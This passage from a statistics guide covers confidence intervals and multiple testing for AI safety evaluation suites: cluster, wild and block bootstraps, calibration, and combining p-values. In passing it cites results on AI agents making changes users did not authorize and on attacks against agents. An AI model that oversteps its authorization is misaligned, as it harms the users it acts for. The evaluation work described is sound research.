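2. From the *n* observed units, draw *n* at random with replacement. Some units will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the statistic on this resample in the same way as on the original data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval. The standard deviation of the results is the bootstrap standard error.

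To compare two models on the same items, the evaluator keeps both models' results for each item together in every resample. Extra resamples make the percentiles more precise but add no information about the system.

For a plain average over many items, a bootstrap interval has little advantage over one computed from a formula. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed simulated 200 items with five attempts each and found coverage of 95.2% for the bootstrap interval and 94.7% for the formula interval, with almost identical widths.

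### What to resample

Step 1 matters most because it determines the population the interval describes. The table applies five choices to outcome C, in which ten of 200 items succeeded, four of them in one task.

| What the evaluator resamples | What the interval describes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each item | New attempts at these 200 items | None, with one attempt per item |
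| Items within each task | New items in these 40 tasks | 1.2 points |
| Items, ignoring tasks | New items that are all unrelated | 1.5 points |
| Whole tasks | New tasks of the same kind | 2.2 points |
| Tasks, then items within them | New tasks, with some noise counted twice | 2.5 points |

Resampling whole tasks (the cluster bootstrap) gives 2.2 points, the same as the clustered formula. Most safety claims extend to tasks outside the suite, so they require resampling whole tasks. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) derives the error from resampling only the lowest level. That method divides the variance of the highest level by the total number of results instead of the number of top-level units. With 40 tasks of five items each, it would understate the variance between tasks by a factor of five.

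A task's observed rate already varies with the items that happened to be in it, so the hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples every level in turn, counts that noise twice. The Indeed simulation measured this effect one level down, with items as clusters, attempts within them, and a true single-attempt accuracy of 70%.

| Method | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per item | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
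| Whole items, with all five attempts | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Items, then attempts within them | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Items, then one attempt from each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Items, scored by the most common of five answers | 0% | 8.9 points |

The last method failed because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote rather than that of a single attempt. If there are only two possible answers, a system that is right 70% of the time on each attempt is right about 78% of the time by majority vote of three. An interval around the majority-vote score therefore misses the single-attempt rate.

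Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the hierarchical bootstrap. The simulations had 5 to 50 people who each wrote several texts, so people correspond to tasks and texts to items. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap and only 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap. Both included a small-sample adjustment described below. With about three texts each, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide.

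The number of clusters probably explains the disagreement, since Indeed used at least 100. With 20 clusters, a percentile interval is about 9% too narrow. In Anglin's 30-text setting, double counting widens the interval by about 11%, so the two errors nearly cancel. The hierarchical bootstrap's good coverage there is a coincidence of the design, and it may not hold with a different number of tasks or items.

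Published evaluations differ in what they resample. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding evaluations in a theory of capability, gives an algorithm that resamples items, keeping all rewordings of an item together. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling scenarios, then configurations, then attempts within each app. The apps stay fixed, so the interval applies only to those apps. METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, also resamples at several levels.

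*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a safety suite much like the invented one, with 201 office requests built from 47 templates. The suite tests whether agents make changes the user did not authorize. The paper's intervals come from resampling whole templates 10,000 times, with the same templates drawn for every model. DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes 16.4 points more often than GPT-5.4, with an interval of 8.9 to 24.8 points.

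The same method is less reliable for a subset of the suite. Agents overstepped on 38.8% of ambiguous requests, which is 30.3 percentage points more often than on the others, and the interval for that difference is 9.7 to 53.1. The 45 ambiguous requests must come from about ten templates, since each template produced four or five. Percentile intervals based on ten clusters are nearly a fifth too narrow, though this one would still exclude zero after widening.

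### When successes are rare or absent

In outcome A, as on a single task with no successes, every resample contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whichever unit the evaluator resamples. This also happens in real safety tests. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measured how much a long history raised the success rate of attacks on AI agents. No attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded with or without the history, so the paper lists the model's interval as "Degenerate" and treats the result as a negative control.

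With only a few successes, the interval has some width, but both limits are too low. After one success on 200 independent items, the percentile interval runs from 0% to 1.5%, while the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 2.8%. An evaluator making an absence claim would therefore report an upper limit about half as high as it should be. The lower limit stays at 0% for up to three successes, although a single success proves that the rate is above zero.

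Bowyer and colleagues' simulations showed this undercoverage on average, and Anglin shows that it is severe when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. At a true rate of 95%, the percentile interval covered the true rate 66% of the time with 20 results and 38% of the time with 10. By symmetry, the same figures hold at a true rate of 5%.

Anglin's remedy is to add one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. A five-item task with no successes then gives an interval of 0% to 43%, the same as the Wilson interval. In simulations with independent results, coverage was adequate at every rate and sample size tested. Adding two of each overcorrected, and coverage sometimes fell to about 25%.

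For clustered data, Anglin adds an artificial cluster that contains one success and one failure. This works less well for a suite with no successes. With whole tasks as the unit, it gives an upper limit of 1.5% for outcome A, which is lower than the 1.8% that Clopper-Pearson gives for 200 independent items. Clustering should raise the limit, so an evaluator should not base an absence claim on this interval. Anglin's clustered simulations tested a much easier case, with a rate of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1.

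### Percentile, BCa and bootstrap-t intervals

The percentile interval takes its limits directly from the resampled averages. It assumes that the observed average differs from the true one in the same way that resampled averages differ from the observed one. This assumption fails when successes are rare, because an observed rate that is too low by chance also makes the estimated spread too small, as it does with the usual interval.

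The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval still uses percentiles of the resampled averages but changes which ones. One correction depends on the share of resampled averages that fall below the observed average, and the other on skewness, which the evaluator estimates by leaving out each unit in turn. For outcome C, the corrections replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 5th and 99.3rd, which shifts the whole interval upwards.

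The bootstrap-t interval allows for the noise in the standard error itself. On each resample, the evaluator calculates

*t*\* = (resampled average − observed average) / standard error of the resample

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of *t*\* then replace the usual multipliers of −1.96 and 1.96. The upper limit is the observed average minus the lower percentile times the observed standard error, and the lower limit uses the upper percentile in the same way. For outcome C, the percentiles are −4.2 and 1.5, so the interval extends 4.2 standard errors above the average but only 1.5 below it.

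| Interval for outcome C, by task | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered formula with *t* multiplier | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Percentile | 1.5% | 10.0% |
| BCa | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Bootstrap-t | 1.7% | 14.3% |

The upper limits differ mostly because of the task with four successes. About 36% of the resamples leave it out, and these have both a low average and a small standard error. They raise the bootstrap-t's upper limit, which allows for the possibility that a suite has missed such a task and its standard error is far too small. A suite can easily miss such a task when successes are rare and concentrated, so the allowance is reasonable, but it makes the method unstable. A resample without any successes has a standard error of zero, so *t*\* is undefined. *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference* (2015) reports similarly erratic behaviour from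 a related method that divides by an estimated standard error.

In simulations, no bootstrap variant was consistently accurate in small samples. Anglin found that BCa raised coverage, but coverage was still below nominal with fewer than 75 results when the true rate was 95%. Arawjo tested percentile, BCa, bootstrap-t and other versions and found them overconfident in almost every setting. When two models attempted the same pass-or-fail items, none reached nominal coverage even with 100 items. One version, which adds a little random noise to each resample, did maintain nominal coverage on graded scores, but it became too conservative as samples grew. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

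The problem fades with more data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a bootstrap on simulated items of varying difficulty and found that coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the nominal level with 500 or more items.

No bootstrap variant gives a reliable interval for the worst task's rate. When the evaluator resamples the tasks of outcome C, the highest rate is 80% in about 64% of resamples and 20% in nearly all the rest. The interval cannot extend above the observed maximum, even though another suite might contain a worse task.

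### Coverage with few tasks

Even when successes are common, resampling whole tasks gives intervals that are too narrow if there are few tasks. As with the uncorrected clustered formula, the standard error is too small by a factor of √((*G* − 1)/*G*) for *G* tasks, and the percentiles correspond to a multiplier of about 1.96 instead of the larger *t* value. With five tasks, the percentile interval is therefore about 0.894 × 1.96/2.776 = 0.63 times as wide as the *t* interval. The coverage figures below assume that task averages are normally distributed.

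| Tasks | Percentile interval is narrower by | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 85% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 20 | 9% | 93% |
| 40 | 4% | 94% |

With five tasks, if task averages are symmetric around the true rate, a percentile interval can't cover that rate more than 93.75% of the time, whatever its nominal level. A resampled average can't lie outside the range of the observed task averages, so the interval misses the true rate whenever all five fall on the same side of it, which happens 6.25% of the time.

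Coverage can be worse in practice than this table shows. Qiu found 85% coverage with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed below 90% until there were 20 people. Analytic intervals that used both the effective sample size and the *t* multiplier did better there. An adjusted Wilson interval is therefore a better default than a bootstrap for a plain success rate on a suite with few tasks.

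### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every task in every resample and randomly flips the sign of each task's deviation from the rate being tested. To test whether a suite's average success rate differs from 5%, the evaluator subtracts 5% from each task's rate and calculates a *t* statistic from these differences. The evaluator then multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the statistic is at least as far from zero as the original. All of a task's items get the same sign, which preserves their correlation.

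These random signs are Rademacher weights. With five tasks, there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. The original pattern and its opposite always give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, so the test's two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. This means no result from five tasks can be significant at the 5% level. For example, if the tasks have success rates of 60%, 80%, 80%, 100% and 100%, an ordinary *t*-test against a success rate of 5% gives a p-value below 0.001, but the wild cluster bootstrap gives 0.0625. With six tasks, the minimum falls to 0.031.

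Weights with more possible values avoid this limit. Webb's six-value weights allow 7,776 patterns for five tasks, although they can't add information that the five tasks don't contain. Mammen's weights, another alternative to Rademacher weights, take the value −0.62 with probability 72% and 1.62 with probability 28%. *Two-Point Dependent Wild Bootstrap for Weakly Dependent Estimating Equations* (Nishi and Yamagata, 2026) explains that these weights preserve the skewness of the data, which Rademacher weights remove.

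Researchers disagree about how far to trust these tests. *How Reliable are Bootstrap-based Heteroskedasticity Robust Tests?* (Pötscher and Preinerstorfer, 2020) searched for the worst cases in small regressions with independent errors of unequal variance. It examined 960 combinations of test statistics and wild bootstrap methods. With 10 observations, 826 of these combinations could reject a true null hypothesis almost every time at the 5% level, for at least one regression design and pattern of variances. Across samples of 10, 20 and 30, only two methods avoided severe failure at the 5% level, and both used Mammen's weights.

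Nishi and Yamagata instead simulated typical time series and found that Rademacher weights usually kept the size closer to nominal than Mammen's. Both findings can hold because a method can do well on typical data and still fail badly on unusual data. Testing one average is less risky than fitting a regression. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer note an earlier result, which they say needs corrections, that some wild bootstrap tests have exactly the right size when the test covers every parameter in the model, as a test of one average does. For Rademacher weights, this result relies on symmetric errors, and pass-or-fail results at a 5% rate are far from symmetric.

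### The block bootstrap for ordered data

When results are correlated over time, resampling them one at a time destroys that correlation. The block bootstrap instead draws blocks of consecutive results and joins them until the new series is as long as the original. This preserves the correlation within each block but breaks it at every join.

In the earlier example of 75 weekly rates, autocorrelation tripled the variance of the average. Resampling blocks of five weeks would reproduce only about a 2.2-fold increase. Blocks of 15 weeks would raise this to 2.7-fold, but each resample would then contain just five blocks, which brings back the problems of having five tasks.

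*Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) concludes that no proven method exists for choosing the block length from the data. It therefore calibrates the interval with a second round of resampling that uses blocks half as long. Nishi and Yamagata avoid blocks by making the random signs of the wild bootstrap correlated over time. The correlation between two signs serves as the lag weight in a HAC formula, so the evaluator still has to choose how quickly the correlation fades over time.

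### Four methods compared on agent data

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares naive confidence intervals, an item-level bootstrap, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate all levels of the data together and use results from each task to inform the estimates for the others. It applies these methods to question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, and on the agent benchmark it also tests how well they work with less data.

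The two methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates of performance, which could make models look significantly different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical models were the most stable on the agent benchmark. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's. (An earlier analysis by the UK AI Security Institute estimated this kind of effect on GAIA, by asking how success changes when a model puts more effort into reasoning.)

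These results are a good reason to try a hierarchical model on a small agent suite, but they show stability rather than coverage. A method that pulls estimates towards a common average will change less when data are scarce, whether or not that average is right. Nobody knows the true success rates on a real agent benchmark, so agreement between small and large samples can't show that an interval contains the true rate. A bootstrap only supplies error bars for whatever statistic the evaluator calculates, so part of the difference between the two methods comes from comparing raw estimates with pooled ones.

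The study makes all its models available in HiBayES, a package that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (*HiBayES*, 2025) designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 results as well as larger ones. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of what such a model can add. Two models truly differed across three tasks, one of which had few questions, but the bootstrap interval for the difference, −5.9 to 1.0 points, included zero. A hierarchical model with prior information about the tasks reduced the noise from the task with few questions, though that advantage depends on the prior information being right.

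### Calibrating an interval

A nominal 95% interval may not have 95% coverage, so bootstrap calibration adjusts the nominal level to try to correct the coverage. *Generative Multiple-purpose Sampler for Weighted M-estimation* (2020) credits the idea to Hall and Martin (1988). The usual version is the double bootstrap.

1. Draw an outer resample from the observed data. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
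2. Treat each outer resample as if it were a new study. Draw 1,000 inner resamples from it and read off intervals at several nominal levels, such as 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%.
3. For each level, count the share of the 1,000 intervals that contain the original observed average. This works because the observed data are the population in this simulation, so their average is the true value.
4. Find the nominal level whose measured coverage is 95%, and calculate an interval at that level from the original data.

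The table shows the result for the percentile interval in outcome C, with whole tasks as the unit.

| Nominal level | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| 95% | 85% |
| 98% | 91% |
| 99% | 96% |

The evaluator would choose a level of about 99%, which widens the interval from 1.5–10.0% to 1.0–12.0%. Most of the misses at the 95% level came from outer resamples that left out the task with four successes.

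Calibration can also lower the nominal level when intervals are too wide. In a causal-inference example with 50 observations, *Moderating the Mediation Bootstrap for Causal Inference* (2024) found that a nominal level of 77% was enough for 95% coverage.

The procedure requires no new runs of the AI system, only computing time. With 1,000 resamples at each level, the evaluator calculates the statistic a million times. This is quick for an average, but a hierarchical model that takes a minute to fit would need almost two years on one processor. *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation* (2014) tested a shortcut with one inner resample for each outer one. With samples of 20 and 40, the full method had more accurate coverage than the shortcut. The full method used 10√*B* inner resamples for each of *B* outer ones, so 700 outer resamples required about 185,000 inner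 ones in total. For some statistics, an analytical approximation can replace the inner loop, as in *Smoothed and Iterated Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Parameter Vectors* (2013).

The number of outer resamples limits how precisely coverage can be measured. With 1,000 of them, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so 94% and 95% are hard to tell apart.

### When there are too few data to simulate from

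The double bootstrap treats the observed data as the population, so it cannot account for anything missing from the data. In outcome A, every outer resample contains only failures, so every interval runs from 0% to 0% and contains the "true" rate of 0%. Calibration would therefore estimate coverage at 100%, even though the interval carries no information.

The same circularity affects outcome C, though less visibly. The simulation assumes that exactly one task in 40 has a success rate of 80%, because that was the proportion in the suite. The suite is too small to rule out a population proportion of one in 20 or one in 400, and in either case the estimated coverage would be for the wrong population.

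The evaluator can avoid this circularity by simulating from assumed values instead. For an absence claim with a margin of 5%, the simulation generates suites with a true rate of 5%, the same number of tasks and items, and an intraclass correlation taken from pilot data. The evaluator repeats this for every plausible correlation and chooses a nominal level that gives adequate coverage for all of them. The result depends on assumptions that are stated openly, so a regulator can challenge them.

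Such a simulation can also show that no nominal level will reach the target coverage. In the earlier example of 40 tasks whose items always succeed or fail together, about 13% of suites contain no successes. Their percentile intervals have zero width at every level, so coverage can never exceed about 87%. The evaluator would have to start from an interval that has some width even when there are no successes, such as a Wilson interval with an effective sample size based on the assumed correlation.

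Pötscher and Preinerstorfer discuss the same strategy for tests, in which a researcher simulates a test's size and switches to another test if the size is too high. They call it "a stab into the dark" because nothing guarantees that any of the available tests will have a low enough size. They prefer to keep the original test statistic and calculate a critical value large enough to control the test's size in the worst case.

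### Checks on data with no real difference

Evaluators can also test a comparison method on real results for which the null hypothesis is true, most simply by comparing a model with itself. The evaluator runs the model twice on every item and applies the full analysis as if the two sets of results came from different models. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of such comparisons. One comparison is not enough to check this rate, so the evaluator needs many pairs of runs, or several models each compared with itself.

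This check catches errors in the code, duplicated results and settings that changed between runs. It covers only the noise between attempts, because both sets of results come from the same model on the same items, so it can't show whether the interval correctly accounts for the choice of tasks.

To shuffle model labels within items, the evaluator takes existing results from two models and flips a coin for each item to decide whether to swap them. This removes any consistent advantage while leaving item difficulty unchanged. The evaluator repeats the shuffle 1,000 times, runs the analysis on each shuffled dataset, and counts how often the difference is significant. If a nominal 5% test is significant in 12% of shuffles, its p-values are too small.

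The unit swapped by each coin flip must match the claim, as the resampling unit does. Two models can be equally good on average while one is better at some tasks and the other at the rest. Swapping individual items breaks up these patterns and makes the shuffled differences too small. Suppose each task has five items and the differences within a task have an intraclass correlation of 0.5. An analysis that treats items as independent would pass the item-level check, yet would wrongly find a difference on about 26% of new suites. Swapping whole tasks preserves the patterns and reveals the error.

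It is also better to run these checks on the whole analysis than on its parts. Arawjo tested the software's automatic choice of methods from end to end, because methods that work separately can fail in combination.

Neither check detects a scorer that favours one model's style, because in a self-comparison the bias affects both sets of results equally, and shuffling removes it along with any real difference. Arawjo found that close agreement between an AI judge and human raters does not protect against this bias. On five-point ratings, several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90 when the risk of false positives was highest. To rule out the bias, the evaluator needs human scores for a random sample of both models' answers.

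## Counting the tasks that test significant

Shuffling the labels 1,000 times and testing for a difference each time gives the method's rejection rate, which should be 5% when there is no real difference. Testing each of a suite's 40 tasks also gives a rejection rate, but this rate is evidence about the AI system only when compared with the share of tasks that would be significant by chance.

### Outcome B, task by task

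The table shows a typical distribution of outcome B's 40 or so successes across tasks, next to outcome C. The p-value is the chance of at least that many successes on a task's five items if its true success rate were 5%.

| Successes out of 5 | P-value | Tasks in outcome B | Tasks in outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 2 | 0 |
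| 4 | 0.00003 | 0 | 1 |

All 40 tasks in outcome B have the same true rate of 20%, but an evaluator who calls a task significant at two or more successes would find 11 significant tasks and 29 that look clean. This rule detects a 20% rate only 26% of the time.

Statisticians call this vote counting. When each test is weak, adding tests can make it less reliable. If the evaluator reports a problem only when most tasks test significant, the chance of reporting one is 17% with three tasks like these and about 1 in 2,700 with 40.

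A single test on all 200 items makes far better use of the same results. If every item had a 5% chance of success, 16 or more successes would occur 4.4% of the time, so 16 is the threshold for a 5% test. At a true rate of 20%, fewer than 16 successes would occur less than once in 100,000 suites. Raising the threshold to about 20 to allow for clustering would still keep the chance of a miss below 1 in 1,000.

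Pooling can also change the question. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compared forecasting methods with the one their company uses to predict its monthly sales. For the company's total sales, they pooled 126 forecast errors and found no method significantly better than the company's. For sales to each of 1,887 customers, they pooled 66,068 errors and, using the same test, found 19 of 24 methods significantly better.

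The amount of error pooled can't be the whole reason the test result changed, though Islam and Mohammed attribute the change to it. The test on 126 errors had enough power to find ten methods significantly worse. When they averaged the customer-level differences within each month, which left only 25 numbers, all 19 methods stayed significantly better. The company's method was poor for individual customers, but this didn't show in the total because their ups and downs largely cancelled out. Similarly, the average in outcome C doesn't show the task with four successes.

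### How many significant tasks to expect by chance

Under the two-successes rule, chance alone makes 2.3% of tasks significant rather than 5%, because no cutoff on five items gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. If every task had a true rate of 5%, an average of 0.9 tasks out of 40 would be significant. The difference between the baselines matters when few tasks are significant. With a baseline of 5%, four or more significant tasks would occur by chance 14% of the time, but with the correct baseline they would occur 1.2% of the time.

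The count is a reasonable test when compared against the correct baseline. An evaluator who required four significant tasks would detect outcome B 99.7% of the time. The result would support the claim that some tasks have rates above 5%, but the count is a poor estimate of how many do.

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained four language models on Arabic poetry, proverbs or cultural knowledge and tested whether the training helped with related material. Of 72 tests on individual runs, five were significant at the 5% level. If every test had a 5% false positive rate, chance alone would produce 3.6 significant results on average. If the tests were also independent, five or more would occur 29% of the time. Attia and colleagues therefore treated the individual results as descriptive and based their conclusions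 on estimates pooled across models.

Their caution was sensible, although the baseline of 3.6 is probably too high. They used McNemar's exact test, which uses only the answers that changed after training. In most comparisons fewer than 20 answers changed in either direction, and in several fewer than ten did. With ten changed answers, the exact test has a false positive rate of 2.1%. If the average rate was 2.5%, chance would produce only 1.8 significant results on average, and five or more would occur about 3% of the time. But each model answered the same questions in three runs, so the tests were not independent, which makes a high count less surprising.

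### When false alarms come together

Suppose a suite has 40 tests, each with an actual size of 5%. On average, two come out significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the standard deviation of the count is √(40 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 1.4. If every pair of rejections has correlation *r*, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 39*r*, which is the design effect with tests in place of items. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 3.

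For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, a correlation of 0.1 between rejections corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the statistics themselves. Tasks that share a simulated network or an erratic scorer could easily be that correlated.

The average number of significant tests stays at two, but they tend to occur together in the same suites. If the correlation follows a beta-binomial model, 45% of suites with no real effects have no significant tests, compared with 13% under independence. Five or more significant tests occur in 15% of suites instead of 5%, so an evaluator who assumed independence and used five as the threshold would raise false alarms about three times as often as intended.

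By bunching false alarms together, correlation raises the chance that a suite has many of them but lowers the chance that it has at least one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of simulations, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests.

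### When an average size of 5% is misleading

Researchers who check a method often run it on many tasks with no real effect and report the average rejection rate. A method can average the intended 5% even if it rejects 1% of the time on half of the tasks and 9% on the rest.

When an evaluator applies one rule to tasks of different lengths, the size of the test can vary between tasks. At a true rate of 5%, the two-successes rule has a size of 0.7% with three items and 8.6% with ten. In a suite with equal numbers of three-item and ten-item tasks, the average size is 4.7%.

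Differences in false-positive rate between tests hardly affect a count of significant tasks if the average rate stays the same. If 20 of 40 independent tests have a rate of 1% and the other 20 have a rate of 9%, they produce two false alarms on average, just as 40 tests at 5% do. The standard deviation of the count is also almost the same, so we can't detect unequal rates from the count.

A developer could truthfully say that the method has an average size of 5% even though the error rate is wrong for every individual task. In half of the tasks, the false alarm rate is 9%, almost twice what the evaluator states, and these tasks produce 90% of all false alarms. In the other half, the test is stricter than intended and misses more real effects.

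Kranz (2024), in *From Replications to Revelations*, found much larger differences in a study of regression methods. Kranz took 608 regressions from published economics research and simulated new outcomes for which the true effects were zero. This gave 3,280 tests, each repeated 10,000 times. Every method had rejection rates near zero on some tests, and most had rates above 50% on a few.

One of the methods uses Bell and McCaffrey's correction, in a version for independent observations. The averages in Kranz's results imply that it rejected about 4.8% of the time overall, but about 24% of the time on a group of 31 tests. Those regressions fit some observation perfectly, which they could not have done without the variable under test. That observation had no residual, so the calculation treated its noise as zero, much as the usual interval does for a task with no successes. Using an overall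 estimate of the noise instead reduced the average excess over 5% from 21 percentage points to 2.3.

Readers can't look for such a group in merged figures. In *When the Benchmark Is the Decision*, Chen (2026) reports the size of a HAC test as one rate across six sets of stock returns, so readers can't tell whether the test did badly on one of them. The rate ranged from 2.7% to 6.8% depending on how Chen simulated the null data, partly because of simulation noise. Consecutive sets overlap by about 90%, so the six probably cover a narrower range of conditions than six unrelated sets would.

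It is therefore better to report the size for each task, or at least for groups of tasks with similar numbers of items and success rates. With 1,000 simulated data sets per task, the highest of 40 measured sizes would be about 6.5% even if every true size were 5%, so a maximum near that level is no cause for concern.

### Combining p-values

When only p-values are available for each task, or when the tasks use different kinds of score, the evaluator can combine the p-values. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms:

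*X* = −2 × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

If no task has an effect and the *N* tests are independent, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*N* degrees of freedom. Stouffer's method instead converts each p-value to a standard normal score *z*ᵢ, so that a one-sided p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.645, and calculates

*Z* = Σ *z*ᵢ / √*N*

In both cases, the null hypothesis is that no task has an effect. A significant result is therefore evidence that at least one task has an effect, but it doesn't show which.

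Several results that are not significant individually can be strong evidence together. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) compared two programs that analyse grammar on seven kinds of English text. One program scored higher on all seven, but only two of the differences had p-values below 0.05. The other five p-values were between 0.08 and 0.17. Counting the significant results gives two out of seven, but five p-values that low would rarely occur together by chance.

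Dror and colleagues use a method that can support a stronger claim, that there are effects on at least *u* of the *N* data sets. The analyst discards the *u* − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. If the result is still significant, the effects can't all be in the data sets whose p-values were discarded. The analyst then raises *u* until the result is no longer significant. With Fisher's method for combining the p-values, they found that the program was better on at least five of the seven kinds of text. With a version based on the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining, they could establish an improvement on only one.

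Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent. The table shows how often each method claimed at least one effect in simulations with 100 data sets and no real effects.

| Method | Independent data sets | Partly correlated data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Counting p-values below 0.05 | 96% | 94% |
| Fisher | 2% | 23% |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 5% |

Tasks in a safety suite often share tools or source material, so an evaluator should check for correlation between tasks before relying on Fisher's method.

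The methods also suit different patterns of results. The next table applies four of them to outcomes B and C. (Stouffer's method can't use a p-value of 1, which becomes a score of minus infinity, so the table uses mid-p values for it.)

| Method | Claim it can support | P-value, outcome B | P-value, outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on all 200 items | The average rate is above 5% | Below 10⁻¹² | 0.55 |
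| Stouffer | Some task's rate is above 5% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.40 |
| Fisher | Some task's rate is above 5% | 0.00002 | About 1 |
| Smallest p-value × 40 | Some task's rate is above 5% | 0.046 | 0.0012 |

The first three methods add up evidence, so they easily detect a moderate effect on every task but miss a large effect on only one. Multiplying the smallest p-value by 40 finds the extreme task in outcome C but only just reaches significance in outcome B.

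Fisher's method does particularly badly in outcome C because a task with no successes adds nothing to *X*, whereas each task would add 2 on average if *X* followed the chi-squared distribution. Simulating suites with a true rate of 5% gives a better reference distribution, but the p-value is still about 0.2.

An evaluator who wants to detect both patterns can plan two tests and divide the 5% false-alarm risk between them. For the invented suite, one rule that would catch both outcomes is to raise an alarm at 16 or more successes in total, or at four or more on any one task. If every item had an independent 5% chance of success, the first condition would occur 4.4% of the time and the second about 0.1%, so the total risk of a false alarm would be below 5%.

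### Naming the tasks

A developer who wants to fix a problem needs to know which tasks have it. Three standard corrections produce a list of tasks.

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tasks. For 40 tasks the threshold is 0.00125, so a five-item task needs three successes to test significant. The chance of any false entry on the list of significant tasks is then at most 5%, whatever the correlation between tasks.

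Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but can identify more tasks as significant. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of listed tasks that are false positives. The evaluator sorts the p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *k* × 0.05/*N*, and lists the first *k* tasks. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

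In outcome C, all three flag only the task with four successes. In outcome B, all three flag two of the 40 tasks that truly have the problem, the two with three successes. Raising the allowed false discovery rate from 5% to 10% would extend the Benjamini-Hochberg list to all 11 tasks with two or more successes.

A false discovery rate applies to the whole list of significant results, not to each entry. A weak result also gets onto the list more easily when other results are strong. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants anticipate users' needs, examined 36 correlations between benchmark scores. Three of the six correlations between one part of ProactBench and existing benchmarks were significant before correction. All three remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but none did under Holm. At least 28 of the 36 results passed Benjamini-Hochberg, so its threshold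 was at least 0.039, close to the uncorrected 0.05.

Borderline results can depend on details of the analysis. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. An equally defensible statistical model of the same data gave one of those three a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Adjusted p-values can also look more informative than they are. In *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, three pairs have the same adjusted p-value of 0.065 because Holm's procedure requires a weaker result's adjusted p-value to be at least as high as a stronger one's.

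### The most extreme task

Reporting only the worst task also involves multiple testing, even if the evaluator calculates just one p-value. If all 40 tasks had a true rate of 5%, the worst one would have a 60% chance of showing two or more successes. The evaluator could then report a success rate of at least 40% with a p-value of 0.023 or lower, even though that task was no different from the others.

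If the tasks are independent, the correct p-value for the worst of *N* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 40 tasks, this gives 0.60 when the worst task has two successes, 0.045 when it has three and 0.0012 when it has four.

The interval for the worst task needs a similar correction. For the task with four successes in outcome C, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 28%. Because this task was picked as the worst of 40, the evaluator can divide the 5% error by 40 and calculate a 99.875% interval, which starts at 11%. The rate is still clearly above 5%, but the evidence that it is several times higher is weaker than the 95% interval suggests.

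### Which claims need a correction

In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) argues that researchers often correct when they shouldn't. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, so a researcher who concludes that "at least one" effect exists needs a correction. But the chance of a false positive on any particular test is still 5%. In Rubin's view, a researcher who makes a separate claim about each test needs no correction, however many tests there are, and correcting anyway reduces power for no benefit.

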